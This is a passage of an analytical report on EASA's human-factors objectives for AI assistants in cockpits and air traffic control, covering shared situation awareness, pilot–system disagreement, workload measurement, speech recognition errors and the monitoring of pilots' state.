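Under HF-01, the system should build its own situation representation. EASA expects the applicant to give the system the relevant data over a long enough period for every task allocation it might work under, and enough computing power to process the data in time. The period matters for handovers because a system that takes over the radio halfway through an approach needs to have processed the earlier calls. Otherwise, it will start work without information on the clearances the controller has already given.

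HF-02 requires the system to reinforce the user's own situation awareness. EASA reasons that users will consult the system because it can monitor far more parameters than a person can. Since users don't need all the data, the system should select information that suits the phase of flight, the user's current task or a specific request.

The more a pilot's understanding of the situation comes from the system, the less their agreement shows that both are right. If the system has the wrong wind and the pilot reads the wind from its display, both will have the same wrong value and no discrepancy will reveal the error.

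HF-03 requires the system to enable and support shared situation awareness. Its means of compliance adds that the shared awareness should reflect the end user's, and that the system should be able to modify its own situation awareness at the user's request. Neither provision covers cases where the user is wrong.

### A pilot who thinks the runway is clear

Suppose a single pilot is flying an airliner by hand towards a runway in patchy fog, while a Level 2B system handles the radio. The tower has cleared the aircraft to land, and the pilot believes the runway is empty. At 500 feet, about 40 seconds before touchdown, an infrared camera detects a vehicle on the runway.

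Read literally, HF-03 favours adopting the pilot's belief. If the pilot tells the system that the runway is clear, the system should revise its picture, which would remove the vehicle from the data that drive its alerts. Both pictures would then contain the pilot's mistake. This would also defeat HF-07, under which the system should detect poor decisions, because landing looks sensible when the vehicle is missing from the data.

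Keeping the detection without telling the pilot is hardly better. The pilot would continue towards the vehicle, or the system might use its share of authority to prepare for a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) while the pilot was still trying to land.

The system should flag the conflict: "Vehicle on runway. Go around." The warning doesn't require certainty, because an unnecessary go-around usually uses some fuel and adds a few minutes, while a collision could kill people.

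EASA's own definition offers a way to reconcile this with HF-03. A situation representation includes the state of the end user, so the system can store "camera detects vehicle" and "pilot believes runway clear" as separate entries. The shared picture reflects the pilot's belief without treating it as a fact about the runway, and the conflict between the two entries triggers the alert.

The pilot may still reply, "No, it's clear." How far that should change the system's estimate depends on what the pilot is relying on. By Bayes' rule,

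*odds of a vehicle after the reply* = *odds before it* × *P*(reply | vehicle) / *P*(reply | no vehicle).

In a hypothetical example, a vehicle is on the runway in one approach in 10,000, and the camera system raises an alert on 95 per cent of those approaches and 1 per cent of the others. When the runway is clear, the pilot always reports it as clear.

| Evidence so far | Chance of a vehicle |
|---|---|
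| No alert or reply yet | 1 in 10,000 |
| Camera alert | 1 in 106 |
| Alert, then "clear" from a pilot who can see the runway and would miss 1 vehicle in 100 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Alert, then "clear" from a pilot in fog who would miss 90 vehicles in 100 | 1 in 118 |

The reply is the same in both cases, but it is a good reason to dismiss the alert only when the pilot can see the runway. These figures assume that the pilot and the camera make mistakes independently. An applicant might prefer a simpler rule that is easier to test. The pilot could silence the alert and stop the system from acting on it, but could not delete the detection, and the alert would return if another sensor picked up the vehicle.

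Sometimes the human has information that the AI lacks. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, analysed what seems to be an earlier version of the Alicante runway assistant. When a flying school starts operations unannounced, its aircraft appear on the radar but have no electronic strip, the label that the assistant uses to place each flight in the sequence. The controller has to create the strips by hand and find a way to fit the aircraft into the sequence. It would be dangerous here if the assistant did not revise its picture of the traffic.

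HF-03 therefore has a sound purpose, but it should distinguish between adding a fact the system lacks and overruling evidence it has. According to 120magl and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the newer drafts keep the general idea, but neither blog post covers whether the shared picture must still reflect the user's own.

### When the two pictures match

HF-27, the objective on errors in human-AI resource management, includes a stricter version of the same idea. The applicant should demonstrate through user trials that the system's representation is "representative of the situation awareness of the end user". EASA applies this even at Level 2A, where the end user and the system don't need a shared view.

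A system could satisfy this demand perfectly by copying everything the pilot believes. Suppose an applicant pauses a simulator 100 times, asks the pilot about the situation, and compares the answers with the system's data and with the truth. The pilot is right 90 times. One system copies the pilot, while another forms its own picture and is right 95 times:

| Result, out of 100 pauses | Copying system | Independent system |
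|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90 | 87 |
| Only the system right | 0 | 8 |
| Only the pilot right | 0 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 2 |
| **Pictures match** | **100** | **89** |

The independent system has the lower score for matching, but it could help the pilot correct eight mistakes. It could also lead the pilot to abandon three correct beliefs, so the applicant would need to measure how long each mismatch takes to come to light and whether the pilot and the system settle on the correct version.

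*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) supports this emphasis on process, describing shared awareness as something a team keeps rebuilding through communication, monitoring and cross-checks that reveal and resolve discrepancies. It also warns that the theory assumes tasks, goals and teammates' behaviour are bounded enough for these exchanges to lead to a shared understanding. If a system revised its plan every ten seconds, the pilot could be questioning a plan that the system had already replaced.

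Designers can look for likely mismatches before any trial. Kirwan and colleagues drew diagrams of what the controller and the runway assistant each do at every moment, to find points where they could be "out of synch". For example, if the connection between the assistant and its display breaks, the controller doesn't receive the new sequence and keeps working from the old one. Even with a working connection, displaying a change doesn't ensure shared awareness, since some participants in an early trial missed the arrows that marked a changed sequence.

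### Four ways for the system to disagree

HF-05 to HF-08 cover disagreements about what to do rather than about the facts. They apply in different circumstances, and EASA is more specific about the human's reply in some than in others.

| Objective | Circumstances | What the system should do | How it should handle the human's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF-05 | Complex but normal operations | Identify a suboptimal strategy and argue for a better one | Process and act on a rejection |
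| HF-06 | Complex and abnormal operations | Share a diagnosis, its root cause, a way to resolve it and the expected consequences | Process and act on the user's arguments |
| HF-07 | Time-critical situations | Detect poor decisions, alert the user and assist | Not specified |
| HF-08 | Inconsistent tasks or strategies | Propose alternatives and support its positions | Work towards agreement |

EASA's reason for HF-05 is cognitive tunnelling, in which a person under stress fixes on one solution and stops considering others. Suppose a captain is trying to maintain a fuel-saving continuous descent while closing on a slower aircraft. The system predicts the outcome of the captain's plan, calculates an alternative and shows the difference: "Level off for two minutes. 40 kg more fuel, safe spacing restored." EASA suggests comparing solutions by time, workload, distance flown and similar measures,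 and making the reasons available.

Those measures have no common unit, so "suboptimal" depends on how the designer weights them. An airline that gave more weight to fuel might get a different "improved" solution from one that gave more weight to workload.

EASA also doesn't specify how the system should act on a rejection. A system that keeps repeating its proposal adds to the workload that caused the tunnelling. But if it permanently drops the proposal at the first refusal, it can't help a fixated pilot, who is likely to refuse without considering the proposal. The applicant could have the system drop the proposal, recalculate around the captain's plan, and raise the matter again only if the predicted spacing falls below a set minimum.

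HF-06 is more demanding because the user can reply with reasons. If the system diagnoses a hydraulic failure and the pilot answers that the brakes are responding normally, the system should take that into account and perhaps treat a faulty sensor as the more likely cause. EASA's definition of "abnormal" includes extreme weather, sudden airspace closures and strikes, as well as system failures. But its means of compliance mostly covers the AI diagnosing itself and the services it depends on. In EASA's example, a system that issues clearances to aircraft should be able to determine that the transmitter has failed and nobody is receiving its messages. An applicant whose system helps with engine failures would find much less guidance.

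Under HF-08, the human and the system can work towards a solution together, or each can prepare one separately and then compare the two. Working separately takes longer, but the two opinions are more independent. The pilots who had picked Casablanca before the assistant recommended it got this kind of check on their choice.

The system should also choose which information to use to support its position, which can lead to one-sided arguments. If the diversion assistant recommended Shannon for its long runway and light crosswind without mentioning that Cork was 12 minutes nearer, it would mislead the captain even though every statement was true. An applicant would do well to require the system to present the strongest fact against each proposal alongside the facts in its favour.

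### What makes a decision poor

HF-07 requires a standard for identifying poor decisions before their outcomes are known. A captain who waits for fog to lift until there is too little fuel to divert has made a poor decision, even if the fog lifts in time. Diverting early to a suitable airport would have been a good decision, even if an aircraft with a burst tyre then blocked the runway there.

EASA accepts that a decision can only be judged on the information available to the person making it and the goals they have to balance. In the runway case, a pilot who has a landing clearance and can't see the vehicle is making a reasonable decision to land. That decision isn't poor under EASA's definition, so HF-07 would not strictly apply, even though the pilot urgently needs a warning.

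The system has to separate missing information from a bad choice. In decision theory, the expected loss of an option *a*, given information *I*, is

*R*(*a* | *I*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *I*) × *L*(*a*, *s*),

where the sum covers every possible situation *s*, and *L* is how bad it would be to have chosen *a* in that situation. A decision is poor if its expected loss exceeds that of the best option by more than some margin *m*. When a decision passes this test on the pilot's information but fails on the system's, the system should supply the missing fact. When it fails even on the pilot's information, the system should challenge the choice.

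This makes the standard precise, but it is still hard to set. Somebody has to choose *L* and *m*, which means deciding how many minutes of delay are worth a small reduction in the risk of running off the runway. Experienced captains would probably disagree about that. EASA's means of compliance tends to avoid the problem by having the system identify a "more optimal suggestion". If identifying one were enough, any departure from the system's preferred option would count as poor.

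Two narrower standards mostly avoid weighing criteria against each other. A decision could count as poor if it breaches a known limit, such as the final fuel reserve, or if another option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Both standards can be tested in advance, but neither is perfect. A captain with a fire on board may be right to land in a crosswind above the limit. The system would also stay silent on many real dilemmas, such as choosing between a nearby airport with a short runway and a distant one with a long runway. When there are only seconds to decide, it seems better for the system to stay silent on a close call than to start an argument.

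False alerts are the other reason for a narrow standard. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 time-critical decisions are poor, and that the system detects nine of them but also flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. It would give about 59 alerts, and about 50 of them would interrupt a pilot who was making a sound decision.

EASA suggests detecting voice stress as a sign that someone may be deciding too quickly. Stress might help identify a time-critical situation, but it is weak evidence of a mistake, because a pilot who wrongly believes the runway is clear may sound calm.

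EASA also wants the alert to leave the pilot enough time to act. At 500 feet, the pilot can still go around, but if the alert comes as the wheels touch the runway, acting on it may also be dangerous, even if the alert is correct.

### Proxima, from Paris to Frankfurt

Proxima, the virtual co-pilot for an airliner with a single pilot, is EASA's one use case meant to combine these abilities. In 2024 EASA found "no compelling example" of a Level 2 system outside research, so a task force of its scientific committee invented Proxima to describe what Level 2B might do at its full potential.

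Proxima and the pilot share the work of flying, navigating, communicating and managing the aircraft's systems. Proxima can extend the landing gear, enter the route in the flight computer, talk to controllers, and identify and manage failures. The controllers know they are dealing with an AI and tell the pilot if they doubt it is working properly.

The scenario begins at about 10,000 feet, during the descent towards Frankfurt. The automatic flight control system fails, the autopilot disconnects, and the pilot decides to fly the rest of the approach by hand. Proxima monitors the aircraft, the pilot and any deviation from the planned path. Depending on what it detects, it can interpret information for the pilot, start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or contact air traffic control. EASA also has it monitor "the still functioning AP" (autopilot), which is puzzling because the autopilot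 has just failed.

Conventional automation can already carry out many of the individual actions, but choosing when to perform them is new. If Proxima extends the landing gear early while the pilot is struggling to hold speed, the extra drag makes hand-flying harder. To avoid that, Proxima needs to predict the flight path and estimate how the pilot is coping.

For the estimate, EASA lists cameras, eye tracking, pupil size, grip strength, sweat, and heart and brain signals. These could reveal that a pilot has collapsed, and perhaps that a pilot is heavily loaded, but they reveal much less about the pilot's situation awareness. Eye tracking can record that the pilot looked at the altimeter, which is fair evidence of perception, but it can't establish whether the pilot understood the reading or what they expect to happen next. Proxima is supposed to find mismatches between the information it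 holds and what is available to the pilot, but a pilot can misunderstand information that is on the display.

Pilots may also resist the sensors. ECA and IFALPA call biomonitoring data deeply personal. They want participation to be voluntary and the data never to be used for surveillance or punishment. If pilots can decline, Proxima has to detect incapacitation from fewer signals, such as control movements and unanswered questions.

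Conversation is probably the least speculative part now. General-purpose AI models can discuss a plan, give reasons for it and revise it when given a new fact. An applicant would still have to show that a model does this reliably from live aircraft data, over a noisy radio, and within the few seconds a pilot flying by hand can spare. Kirwan and colleagues described the AI used in aviation at the time as "just more automation", with humans still in command. They were working on several research prototypes, including one that supports a single pilot in an emergency, but their paper reports a design method rather than evidence that such a system can replace a colleague.

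Proxima's use in single-pilot operations is a further obstacle. A working paper for the assembly of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, argues that automation cannot make up for the missing second pilot without compromising safety. It lists workload, fatigue, incapacitation and unmanaged threats among the main risks. If the only pilot collapses, everyone on board depends on Proxima, so its failure could be catastrophic. 120magl reports that NPA 2025-07 excludes systems that carry this risk. If so, the draft rules would not cover Proxima, EASA's only detailed example of a virtual co-pilot.

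The use case stops after classifying Proxima as Level 2B, without working through any of the objectives from HF-01 to HF-08. It therefore illustrates the collaboration EASA hopes for but gives applicants no worked example of compliance. Its statement of benefits also mentions help with a poorly audible radio frequency, which looks like text from the neighbouring use case on radio frequencies. In 2026, EASA suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, which would be a good first question to ask about Proxima.

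### Tool or teammate

EASA introduces its teaming objectives with the prediction that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates", although it admits that nobody can yet fully understand the complexity of human-AI teams. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, lists "Avoid Personification" among the seven principles of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, and tells the industry to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer.

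The FAA gives two main reasons not to treat AI as a person. Doing so blurs responsibility, which should pass to the system's designer when a machine takes over a human task. It also gives pilots the wrong idea of how the machine behaves, because its modes and malfunctions differ from a human's. For example, a model facing unfamiliar data might answer as fluently as ever, without the slowing, hesitation or requests for help that a tired first officer may show.

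The FAA holds that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot or part of crew resource management. Pilots should understand that AI is not "another human with whom they can reason or negotiate". In 2024, the trade publication The Air Current wrote that the emphasis on AI as a tool was part of an emerging industry consensus.

Taken literally, the FAA's position conflicts with HF-05 and HF-08, which require the system to argue for its proposals. The remark on reasoning and negotiating is outdated as a description of what AI can do, but it is still good advice about what to expect from AI. A pilot can improve a plan by exchanging reasons with a machine, without assuming that the machine has a colleague's common sense or any stake in landing safely.

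EASA and the FAA differ more on accountability. EASA leaves the end user accountable for Level 2 operations, whereas the FAA makes the designer and maintainer accountable for the AI unless the law allocates responsibility elsewhere. If a system persuaded a captain to abandon a sound decision by omitting an important fact, the FAA's approach would direct attention to the people who designed the system's arguments. Similarly, the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA want an AI system to have no more authority or liability than any normal aircraft system.

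Developers of digital assistants seem unsure about teaming too. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues, from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, held a workshop with 20 practitioners from JARVIS, an EU project building assistants for cockpits, control rooms and airports. One of the main questions from the workshop was whether to aim for teaming at all or use AI merely as a tool. After comparing the results with guidance from the US National Academies, the researchers concluded that current levels of automation are insufficient for effective teaming.

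That conclusion deserves some weight because it comes from people close to those building these systems. But the workshop lasted only 25 minutes and awarded a badge to the group that listed the most challenges, so it was bound to produce a long list of problems. It also didn't measure any system's performance, and AI has improved a great deal since. The workshop is therefore better evidence of what designers were struggling with than of what AI can do.

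Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues also note that most accounts of teaming require a shared goal, interdependent work, and a joint effort that adapts as it goes. These features describe how people and machines organise a task, so a system can have them without resembling a person. On this reading, EASA's use of "team" is defensible for Level 2B, though the name JARVIS ("Just A Rather Very Intelligent System") is an example of what worried the FAA.

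An applicant could settle much of the dispute by writing the requirements without the word "teammate". HF-05 would become "The system shall predict the outcome of the crew's plan and display any alternative that meets the agreed criteria for improvement." HF-03 would become "The system shall display any safety-relevant difference between its data and what the crew has told it, with the source of each." A system that met this version of HF-03 would have warned the pilot about the vehicle on the runway.

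## Workload and communication between crew and AI

A warning about a vehicle on the runway helps only if the pilot hears it correctly and has enough attention left to act on it. The same is true of the explanations, cross-checks and counter-proposals that EASA wants from an AI-based system. On a busy approach, the pilot may not have enough attention for all of them.

### Measuring workload

An article on test pilots' rating scales in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) defines workload as the mental and physical effort needed to meet the perceived demands of a flight task. Workload depends on what the pilot perceives, so a fuel leak does not add to it until the pilot notices the leak.

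| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | The pilot rates six kinds of demand after the task | Short peaks, and anything the pilot has forgotten |
| Decision-tree scale | Yes-or-no questions lead the pilot to a numbered level of workload | The size of a difference, since the numbers only give an order |
| Secondary task | The pilot also does a small extra job, such as pressing a button at each tone; slow responses suggest little spare capacity | Load on a sense the extra job doesn't use |
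| Physiological signals | Sensors record heart rate, pupil size or brain activity | The cause of a change, which may be bright light or physical effort |

Hart and Staveland introduced the NASA Task Load Index in 1988. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, each rated from 0 to 100. The person then compares the scales in pairs and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. With 15 pairs, the score is

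*TLX* = Σ (*wᵢ* × *rᵢ*) / 15,

where *rᵢ* is the rating on a scale and *wᵢ* is the number of times the person picked it. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings.

A single workload score for a whole landing approach can hide a short peak. Suppose a pilot's tasks take six minutes of a ten-minute approach, including 75 seconds of work in the one minute when the controller changes the runway. An assistant that adds ten seconds of reading to that minute and saves a minute of work elsewhere would reduce the average load from 60 to 52 per cent of the available time, but raise the peak from 125 to 142 per cent. The pilot would have to drop or delay something.

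### The rule on minimum crew

In conventional certification of large aeroplanes, CS 25.1523 requires the applicant to establish a minimum crew sufficient for safe operation, considering each member's workload, the controls they have to reach and the kind of operation. Appendix D to the same specifications lists six basic functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions. It also lists ten workload factors, including the degree and duration of concentrated effort, the communications workload, and the incapacitation of a pilot where the operating rules require two.

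EASA's guidance on the rule describes a time-line analysis like the one above, followed by trials in simulators and in flight. The new design is usually compared with an earlier one proven in service.

Appendix D works well for deciding how many pilots an aircraft needs, but less well for judging one device. A diversion assistant could make two pilots slightly busier without the aircraft needing a third. Appendix D also treats automation mainly as a way to reduce workload. Its factor on automation covers how far it can isolate a failure without the crew's help, but none of the ten factors specifically covers the effort of questioning an automated proposal.

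The rule would matter much more for Proxima, EASA's hypothetical co-pilot for a single-pilot airliner, because Proxima changes the size of the crew. Research that EASA commissioned on leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet sufficiently demonstrate that this is as safe as having two.

Air traffic controllers have no equivalent rule. The EU regulation on air traffic management covers their stress, fatigue and rosters, but, as EASA acknowledges in Issue 02, it does not require equipment designers to consider human factors.

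### The missing section in Issue 02

EASA lists seven themes at the start of the human-factors chapter, including workload management, and promises to cover them "through dedicated objectives". None of the chapter's five sections is about workload, and no objective requires the applicant to measure workload or keep it below a limit. Interface customisation has no section either, although EXP-14 and HF-09 touch on it.

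Workload does appear in the text accompanying other objectives. Under EXP-13, a user with little to do can receive a more detailed explanation. Under HF-09, a busy pilot can hand a check to the system. According to the guidance on HF-21, workload can change a person's speech enough for the software to misinterpret it, and HF-25 lists workload among the conditions to which the system should adapt. Under HF-05, the system compares alternative plans by the workload they would create, so a maker would need a way to calculate workload, and EASA has not supplied one.

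The newer drafts show little sign of filling the gap. EASA's outline of human factors from September 2026 doesn't mention workload, and neither does Halldale's long article on NPA 2025-07, which quotes EASA on human-centred design. Both are summaries, so the final texts could still include a workload requirement.

An applicant could test whether the crew's workload in the busiest minute of each phase of flight is no higher with the assistant than without it. The test should include the minute after the assistant fails.

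### How assistance adds work

An AI assistant also creates work, because someone has to monitor it, read its explanations, approve its actions and sort out misunderstandings. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews evidence that people find watching for rare signals demanding, even though they appear to be doing almost nothing. A pilot who monitors Boeing's auto-taxi system instead of steering may therefore get less relief than Boeing expects.

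Automation can also reduce work when there is little of it and add work when there is a lot. Earl Wiener, who studied the computerised cockpits of the 1980s, called this "clumsy automation". Flight computers made cruise easier, but pilots had to re-enter the approach when a controller changed the runway.

Speech could remove much of that typing. Suppose that entering a new route by hand takes 40 seconds. With a voice assistant, the pilot spends 8 seconds speaking, 7 checking the route on the display and 2 approving it, which saves 23 seconds. If a misheard route costs another 90 seconds to notice and repair, the average saving is

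23 − 90*e* seconds,

where *e* is the share of routes the assistant mishears. The assistant saves time on average as long as *e* is below about 26 per cent. At 5 per cent it saves 18.5 seconds, which sounds excellent, but one pilot in 20 ends up 67 seconds worse off than by typing. Noise and hurried speech make that more likely when the pilot is busy.

The best trial results come from air traffic control. Controllers who give an instruction by radio often also have to enter it into the aircraft's label on the radar screen. In *Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels* (2023), Ahrenhold, Helmke and colleagues tested software that filled in the label from the controller's speech. It recognised 92.5 per cent of commands correctly and 2.4 per cent wrongly, and it halved the number of wrong or missing entries. Perceived workload on the NASA-TLX also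 fell, though the drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

A companion paper by Helmke and colleagues reports that manual entry took about three and a half hours in 14 hours of simulation without the software, and about seven minutes with it. The drop in perceived workload was less clear than such a large saving might suggest. Label entry is only part of a controller's job, and checking the software's entries takes attention without requiring a click. An applicant who reported only the time spent clicking would overstate the benefit.

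The benefits of an aid also depend on its reliability. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When it worked reliably, it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Lower workload is therefore not always desirable, since it can mean that people have stopped checking.

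Developers clearly see reduced workload as a selling point. EASA's 2025 AI conference featured Honeywell's research project DARWIN, short for "Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Collaboration". EASA's account of the conference gives no measurements of the project's effect on workload.

### Natural speech and fixed phrases

HF-10 to HF-25 cover communication by speech, gesture and other channels. EASA distinguishes spoken natural language, which is ordinary conversation, from spoken procedural language, which has a small vocabulary and strict word order, much like radio calls.

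Natural language requires no special syntax and lets either side ask for clarification, but it leaves more room for error. A fixed phrase makes clear which quantity it concerns, what the value is and how the listener should acknowledge it, so errors are easier to spot, but the user has to remember the permitted phrases, which takes mental effort. HF-16 requires a syntax that users can learn and apply easily, but comes with no further guidance on how to show that a syntax meets this requirement.

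A mixture of fixed phrases and natural language seems best for a cockpit. Pilots already use a fixed form for orders that change the flight, such as "Set altitude five thousand", but they shouldn't have to memorise a formula to ask a question like "What's wrong with Cork?"

Under HF-10, the system should work out what the user wants and acknowledge it. It should also make its interpretation transparent, so that the user can easily see any mistake. For example, replying "Altitude set, five thousand" instead of "OK" shows the user what the system understood.

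HF-14 requires the system not to interfere with other conversations or activities. EASA expects it to take turns, stay silent when asked, and use tone of voice and closing words to judge when someone has finished. The system may interrupt with an urgent message that nobody is dealing with. Turn-taking is harder in a cockpit than at home, because a pilot who pauses may be waiting for the controller to answer.

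### A misheard descent

Suppose a single pilot is flying an airliner by hand while a Level 2B system handles the radio. The controller clears the aircraft to descend to 5,000 feet after the waypoint DELMO, because another aircraft is crossing underneath. The system relays the clearance by voice, but static covers the words "after DELMO". The pilot replies "Down to five thousand" and lowers the nose.

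EASA would call this a misunderstanding, in which the listener fails to grasp the full literal meaning. In a misinterpretation, the listener hears the words but fills in the unstated part wrongly. If the system had said "after the next waypoint", the pilot might have heard every word and still thought of a different waypoint. Repeating the sentence would probably fix the misunderstanding but not the misinterpretation.

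Under HF-11, the system should detect a possible misunderstanding from the pilot's reply and actions, and notify the pilot. The condition missing from the reply suggests a misunderstanding even before the aircraft starts to descend. Under HF-12, the system should detect a possible misinterpretation from signs such as an unexpected response, repeated requests or later corrections.

HF-13 requires the system to resolve the problem. EASA suggests repeating the message with emphasis on the missing part, adding context, asking a question or using a second sense. At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would lose 1,000 feet, the usual vertical separation between airliners, in 40 seconds, so the system should say "Stop descent. After DELMO. Traffic below" and highlight the waypoint rather than ask what the pilot intended.

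All this assumes that the system recognised the controller's words correctly. The wording of HF-11 and HF-12 focuses on the user's errors, but if the system misrecognises a clearance, it could wrongly correct a pilot who understood it. Reading the clearance back to the controller gives one chance to catch the mistake, and a replay of the original call would give the pilot another.

If the static continues, the system should assess how well the dialogue is working (HF-22). EASA sets no threshold, but its discussion of HF-21 suggests a useful measure, the share of exchanges that succeed the first time. HF-21 requires that the user can turn off natural speech and use another channel instead. The system should confirm that the replacement is working and offer a way back to speech. EASA considers muting the system insufficient, because the information still has to reach the pilot.

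HF-23 requires the ability to switch between natural and procedural speech, and its means of compliance is for the system to change to procedural speech when performance drops. Under HF-21, however, EASA says procedural language "is not an alternative" in noise or when stress alters the user's voice. The two passages are consistent only if the remedy depends on the cause. Fixed phrases help when the problem is ambiguity, but static can obscure them as easily as natural speech, so in noise a clearance should be shown on a screen. Procedural speech would also be a poor remedy for an overloaded pilot, who would have to recall a special syntax.

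The screen has a drawback too, because HF-24 calls for voice when the user's hands are busy, and this pilot is flying by hand. The best compromise would probably be a short vibration to attract attention, followed by the text "5,000 AFTER DELMO" beside the altimeter.

### Gestures and changing channels

EASA's definition of gesture language includes eye movements. Under HF-17, a gesture should suggest its command, so a finger might point up for "climb" and down for "descend". The system shouldn't require gestures from someone whose hands are occupied, and it should offer a way to cancel them. HF-18 requires the system to ignore unintended gestures, HF-19 to recognise the user's intention, and HF-20 to acknowledge that intention with suitable feedback. Red is a bad choice for this feedback because it is reserved for warnings in cockpits.

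HF-18 is probably the hardest of these to satisfy. A captain who points up at a thundercloud while talking to the first officer makes the same movement as one who wants to climb. The applicant could require the pilot to hold a button while gesturing, which would prevent most accidental commands. But the pilot could usually give the command itself by pressing a button, so gestures seem to add little in a cockpit. They may be more useful to a maintenance engineer with dirty gloves.

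Under HF-25, the system should automatically adapt the channel to the user's state, the situation or the user's preferences. EASA qualifies this by saying that the system should initially propose the change and let the user override it. But each proposal is another message to process, and a pilot who doesn't know whether the next clearance will arrive by voice or on a screen has to watch for both. EASA also allows the designer to fix the channel in advance for each task or flight event. That seems a better starting point, and automatic changes could be kept for cases such as static.

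### How well machines listen

Speech recognition has improved greatly, but its accuracy depends heavily on the recording and is also affected by the speaker's accent. In *Whisper-ATC* (2024), Van Doorn, Sun and colleagues trained OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper further on air traffic control speech. The resulting model got 1.17 per cent of words wrong on clean recordings from simulations and 13.5 per cent wrong on live radio. In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025), Wee, Wong and colleagues reached a word error rate of 9.82 per cent on speech with Southeast Asian accents after training on a dataset made for the purpose.

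It is hard to judge safety from these error rates. If errors were independent, a ten-word instruction would contain at least one error about 11 per cent of the time at the lowest rate and about 77 per cent at the highest. Many of those errors would be harmless, such as a garbled "good morning", but one wrong digit in an altitude could be fatal. Ahrenhold and colleagues' count of correctly recognised commands is therefore more useful to an applicant than a word error rate.

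A language model can help by working out what a garbled transcript probably meant. But it may also guess the missing part of a message and produce an instruction that seems complete. In EASA's terms, this would turn a misunderstanding, which the system might detect, into a misinterpretation that looks normal. Speech recognisers can also invent words without a separate language model. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1 per cent of the transcripts from an earlier version of Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. A cockpit system should ask again when it misses a number, however obvious the number seems.

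Language models are already in aviation trials where users have more time than a pilot, who has only a few seconds to check a clearance heard during an approach. At EASA's 2025 conference, Lufthansa Group presented its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model. An engineer on the ground can check such an assistant's diagnosis against the manual. EASA put language models on the agenda again for September 2026.

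### Inferring the user's state

HF-07 and HF-25 both involve estimating a person's condition. EASA suggests voice stress for HF-07 and lists workload, fatigue and available "cognitive resources" under HF-25. Proxima would monitor its pilot in this way throughout the flight.

Inferring workload from brain activity has worked in at least one simulation. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) recorded the brain activity of 12 student air traffic controllers and switched on extra assistance when the signals indicated overload. The assistance came on mostly in demanding periods and reduced the students' workload. But recognising overload in an experienced pilot on an ordinary flight is harder than separating quiet traffic from heavy traffic in a simulator, and few pilots would want to wear electrodes while working.

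Voice and heart rate are easier to record but harder to interpret. People raise their pitch under stress, but also to be heard over noise. A pilot's heart may beat faster during a landing that is going well. Someone who has given up on a problem may look calmer than someone who is solving it. A detector that wrongly reported overload in only 2 per cent of minutes would still do so about twice on a two-hour flight. Each time, the AI might change the communication channel or withhold an explanation the pilot wanted.

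Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the term "emotion recognition", and gives the example of detecting fatigue in professional pilots to prevent accidents. It also excludes merely detecting a gesture or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

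The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a fatigue monitor. Voice stress is less clear, because the recital doesn't list stress as an emotion or a physical state. Workload isn't listed either, though it seems closer to fatigue than to anger or shame. An applicant could rely on the safety exception, but the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines interpret it narrowly and reject general monitoring of stress at work. Using voice stress to shorten a message during an emergency is much easier to defend than letting an airline's managers review a month of stress readings. It is also uncertain how the ban applies to certified aircraft equipment, because Article 2 of the Act leaves some aviation products largely to aviation rules.

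Recordings also raise a privacy problem, because EXP-09 may require storing the user's voice communications and even images of the user's actions for accident investigation. The European Cockpit Association opposes using pilots' data to punish them. It also told Halldale that any use of the data should require pilots' specific collective consent, and that nobody should exploit it commercially. One of the draft ethics objectives that Waller presented in November 2025, ET-03, covers the privacy of personal data. A pilot who expects a manager to see a stress reading may try to sound calm, which would make the detector less accurate.

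An applicant can avoid much of this by estimating workload from the task instead of from the pilot's body. The system already has the phase of flight, the number of active alerts, the radio traffic and the number of unanswered messages. These data don't show how a particular pilot is coping, but they are enough to keep the diversion assistant quiet while the crew is dealing with an engine fire and answering a controller.

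## How the objectives differ from conventional cockpit certification

EASA built many of its AI objectives on CS 25.1302, a general specification on designing the equipment of large aeroplanes around the people who use it. EASA has had this specification since 2007, so some of the objectives are less new than they look. Long before anyone proposed AI for the flight deck, cockpit designers also worked out rules such as holding back minor alerts during take-off, when the crew has no attention to spare for them.

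### The four paragraphs of CS 25.1302

CS 25.1302 covers installed equipment that pilots use from their normal seats. The applicant must show that qualified, trained pilots can safely do their tasks with it, both on its own and together with the rest of the flight deck. The current wording comes from Amendment 28 of EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023).

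| Paragraph | Requirement | What it could mean for the diversion assistant |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The crew has the controls and information that its tasks need | A way to reject the recommendation, and the data to judge it |
| (b) | Controls and information are clear, suitably precise and easy enough to reach for the urgency of the task, and the crew can see the effects of its actions where safety depends on it | Fuel in tonnes to one decimal place, and confirmation of which route the crew has loaded |
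| (c) | Behaviour that matters to the crew is predictable and unambiguous, and the crew can intervene | The crew knows when the list of airports will change, and can freeze it |
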